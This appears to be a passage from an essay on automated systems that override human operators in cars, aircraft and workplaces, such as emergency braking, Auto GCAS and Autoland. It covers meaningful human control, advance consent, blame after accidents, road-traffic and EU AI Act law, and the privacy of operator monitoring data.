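The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. One test is whether the system would behave differently if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The computers on Qantas flight 72 failed in a similar way when they responded to a false sensor value.

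A system that blocks a lane change when another car is alongside responds to the most important fact, since it would release the block if the lane were clear. But the block would also stay on in Inagaki's tanker example, where swerving may be the driver's best chance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be responsive enough for its purpose, not perfectly responsive, so one such case doesn't settle whether the system meets their requirement. It does show why hard protection has to meet a higher standard. A driver can push through a soft protection, which gives the system evidence that it may have missed a reason. With a hard protection, the designers have to anticipate every good reason for an exception. That is fairly easy for a pull-up one second before impact and much harder in city traffic.

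The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander understands both things, so there is a responsibility gap.

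Boeing understood MCAS on the 737 MAX but relied on pilots, whose manuals didn't describe it, to deal with its failures. An automatic takeover can meet the tracing condition only if someone who understands the system well enough accepts responsibility for it before it goes into service.

These conditions suit the case of an unconscious pilot well, because the people who designed and approved the system can exercise control on the pilot's behalf. They are less reassuring for an alert driver whose steering wheel has stopped working, because the car could count as being under meaningful human control even though the driver cannot control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that the conditions do not guarantee good aims. An employer might meet both conditions with a well-understood system that takes tasks from tired workers mainly to speed up production.

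### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely but is still responsible for a crash, because the driver chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to explain how responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. Control may trace back in the same way. A pilot who studies Auto GCAS and chooses to fly with it has decided, while conscious, what should happen after a blackout, so the system carries out the pilot's decision when it pulls the aircraft up.

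This argument is strongest when the person knows what triggers the takeover, what the machine will do and how often it is wrong. Van den Hoven holds that pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check may be responsible for getting "locked in" later. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of the information, so designers have a duty to make the check possible. Lion Air's pilots could not have meaningfully agreed to MCAS.

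Most drivers know much less about their cars than pilots know about their aircraft. Emergency braking comes with the car, often switched on, and a software update can change when it acts. A driver's consent to the old behaviour may not cover the new one. Clear limits would help people know what they have agreed to. For example, an air traffic controller could agree to let an assistant take over routine code changes but never separate aircraft, as the CODA project proposed.

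Consent also includes the right to refuse. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 studies, found that operators generally prefer to control the level of automation themselves. That is a good reason to offer them a choice, although Rouse's dilemma still applies when they are very busy.

The hardest case is an operator who refuses a takeover while it is happening. A pilot short of oxygen may feel fine and cancel an emergency descent. The pilot's earlier, clear-headed decision to allow the takeover should then count for more, as it did when Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. But the machine has to detect whether the pilot is impaired. If it gets this wrong, it will overrule a healthy pilot under an agreement meant only for when the pilot is impaired.

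Consent is even weaker at work, because an employee who can refuse a monitoring system only by giving up the job has not freely agreed to it.

Passengers and bystanders usually have no say. Suppose emergency braking saved ten people in the cars that had it and killed one driver in a car behind. The owners could accept that risk for themselves but not for the driver behind. Other drivers also benefit, because cars that brake automatically are less likely to hit anyone, but nobody asks the public before such cars go on sale, so regulators have to decide on its behalf. This supports the proposal by LeClair and colleagues to set a stricter limit for causing a collision than for failing to prevent one.

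Passengers and people on the ground also have an interest in takeovers. Airline passengers never agreed to fly with an unconscious pilot. A pilot flying alone over empty country has a fair claim to switch off a rescue system, but that claim is much weaker with passengers on board or a town below.

### Who gets the blame?

After an accident, courts may ask whether the operator was careless, the product was defective, or both. Some kinds of liability require only that a person or company caused the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, such as knowledge, intention and the capacity to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that punishing people who lacked such control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. A company may therefore owe compensation for a takeover even if it would be unfair to imprison anyone for it.

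The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame often falls on the nearest human even when that person had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits the description. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some blame for neglecting the job, but Uber had chosen a design that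 depended on constant attention from someone with almost nothing to do.

Blame can extend beyond the operator to the manufacturer. After the 737 MAX crashes, much of it fell on Boeing, though only after two accidents and long investigations. The law can also make it easier to hold a manufacturer liable. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software and is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under it, injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively hard to prove.

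In the first Autoland landing, in Colorado, two conscious pilots left the system on, and no one was hurt. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation, but their company cited the pilot's authority to break any rule as far as an emergency requires. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that Garmin based its safety case on an incapacitated crew. Without the system, such a flight would probably end in disaster, so regulators accepted lower reliability than they require for automatic landings in airliners. As with ground-collision avoidance, a failure rate that is excellent when the pilot has passed out may be much worse than that of a healthy crew.

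The Air Current concludes that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had failed, whether or not they had enough information to supervise the system. The manual gave only a general description of how Autoland works and didn't mention that it can't abandon a landing and try again. Another pilot recorded one of the crew saying over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The crew could have taken back control, so they had some responsibility. But Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for whole flights, suggests asking what information and abilities people need before anyone can hold them accountable. This is a good test, and by it Garmin and the regulators would have shared responsibility for a crash.

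### The law on controlling a car

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries follow but the United States has not joined, says that every driver "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a rule requiring constant human control would forbid a machine from braking on its own. In a paper for the United Nations road-safety forum, however, the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE, 2010) accepted systems that intervene in driving if the driver can override them at any time.

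The rule that drivers must control their vehicles continued to raise doubts about driver assistance, and in 2013 the carmakers' international association proposed new wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). An amendment that took effect in 2016 settled most of the question. Under Article 8(5bis), an assistance system is compatible with the rule if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore allows hard protection, which the driver can't override or switch off, only if it meets the technical rules.

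The convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A later amendment, Article 34bis, treats an approved automated driving system as meeting that requirement while the system is in use. The United Nations treaty record lists the amendment's acceptance in January 2022. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) explains that such a system must do all the steering, braking, monitoring and planning "on a sustained basis". The system must also comply with national law. The article applies only within the country whose rules allow the system.

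Article 34bis does not apply to the assistance systems covered by Article 8(5bis), so a person whose car brakes automatically for two seconds is still the driver. Emergency stopping is harder to classify because the car may do all the driving for ten seconds or more after the driver faints, and it is unclear whether that counts as "sustained". National law, rather than either article, decides who pays after a crash.

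Rules for fully automated cars are still developing. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of these, a draft regulation that the United Nations (2026) received on 28 July, will count as adopted after a six-month period unless enough countries object. A UN group has also been working on a separate agreement about using automated vehicles in traffic, according to the programme of the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025).

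### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, and disregard or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to stop the system safely, for example with a button.

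This may still allow hard protection, because the measures have to be proportionate to the risk and the setting, and the overseer doesn't have to be the operator. A supervisor who can switch a system off between shifts might satisfy part of the article, but that wouldn't help an operator while the system is overruling them.

Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to the takeovers in cars and crewed aircraft. These fall under separate safety laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. The article is more likely to apply directly to relief systems at work, because the Act lists as high-risk any AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. That could include software that takes tasks from an overloaded operator in a control room.

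These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from bodily data, such as a camera system that detects whether a shop assistant is angry, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, and its introductory text specifically excludes systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An employer may therefore use a camera to detect a sleepy lorry driver without needing the exception.

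The introductory text doesn't list workload or stress as either an emotion or a physical state, so overload falls somewhere between the two. A classifier that relies on pulse may react to fear as well as mental effort, so a supplier could find it hard to prove that the system measures only workload. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, not general monitoring of stress at work. An employer would have a stronger legal case if the system ran only during dangerous work and used its estimate only to provide help.

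### Who sees the operator's data?

A system that escapes the ban can still be a serious intrusion. A sensor that detects overload from a worker's heartbeat may also pick up a heart condition, and a pilot could then lose the medical certificate needed to fly. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues, more than half said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing the certificate. If a cockpit sensor reported to the airline or the regulator, some pilots would have a strong reason to defeat it.

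Mistaken readings can do harm even if the system never takes over. When overload is rare, most of a detector's alarms may be false, and a manager who saw only the alarms might conclude that a capable controller couldn't cope. A controller who knows this may worry about the monitor, and that worry could raise the readings.

Employers can also find new uses for safety data. The sociologist Karen Levy studied American lorry drivers, who must use electronic logs so that inspectors can check their hours. She found that companies combined the logs with other tracking to manage drivers' performance more closely. EU data protection law requires special justification for using health data, and regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to an employer's monitoring. If the US impaired-driving mandate takes effect, insurers and the police may want to see what the sensors in private cars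 detected.

One solution is to keep the data inside the machine. EU rules for drowsiness and distraction warnings in new cars require the system to delete its data immediately after processing and forbid sharing it with third parties. This protects the driver, but it can also destroy the evidence of why a car acted, which the driver might need after a wrongful takeover to show that the system was at fault.

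A log of the takeover would reveal much less about the driver than a recording of the driver would. UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars that drive themselves on motorways to log events such as a demand for the driver to take over and the driver's override. A similar log for other takeovers could store the time, the trigger, the machine's action and the operator's response, without video of the operator's face or hours of heartbeat data. Investigators could not always tell from this log why a classifier made a mistake, so they might also need sensor data from the few seconds before the takeover. Auto GCAS largely avoids the privacy problem because it needs no data about the pilot's body.
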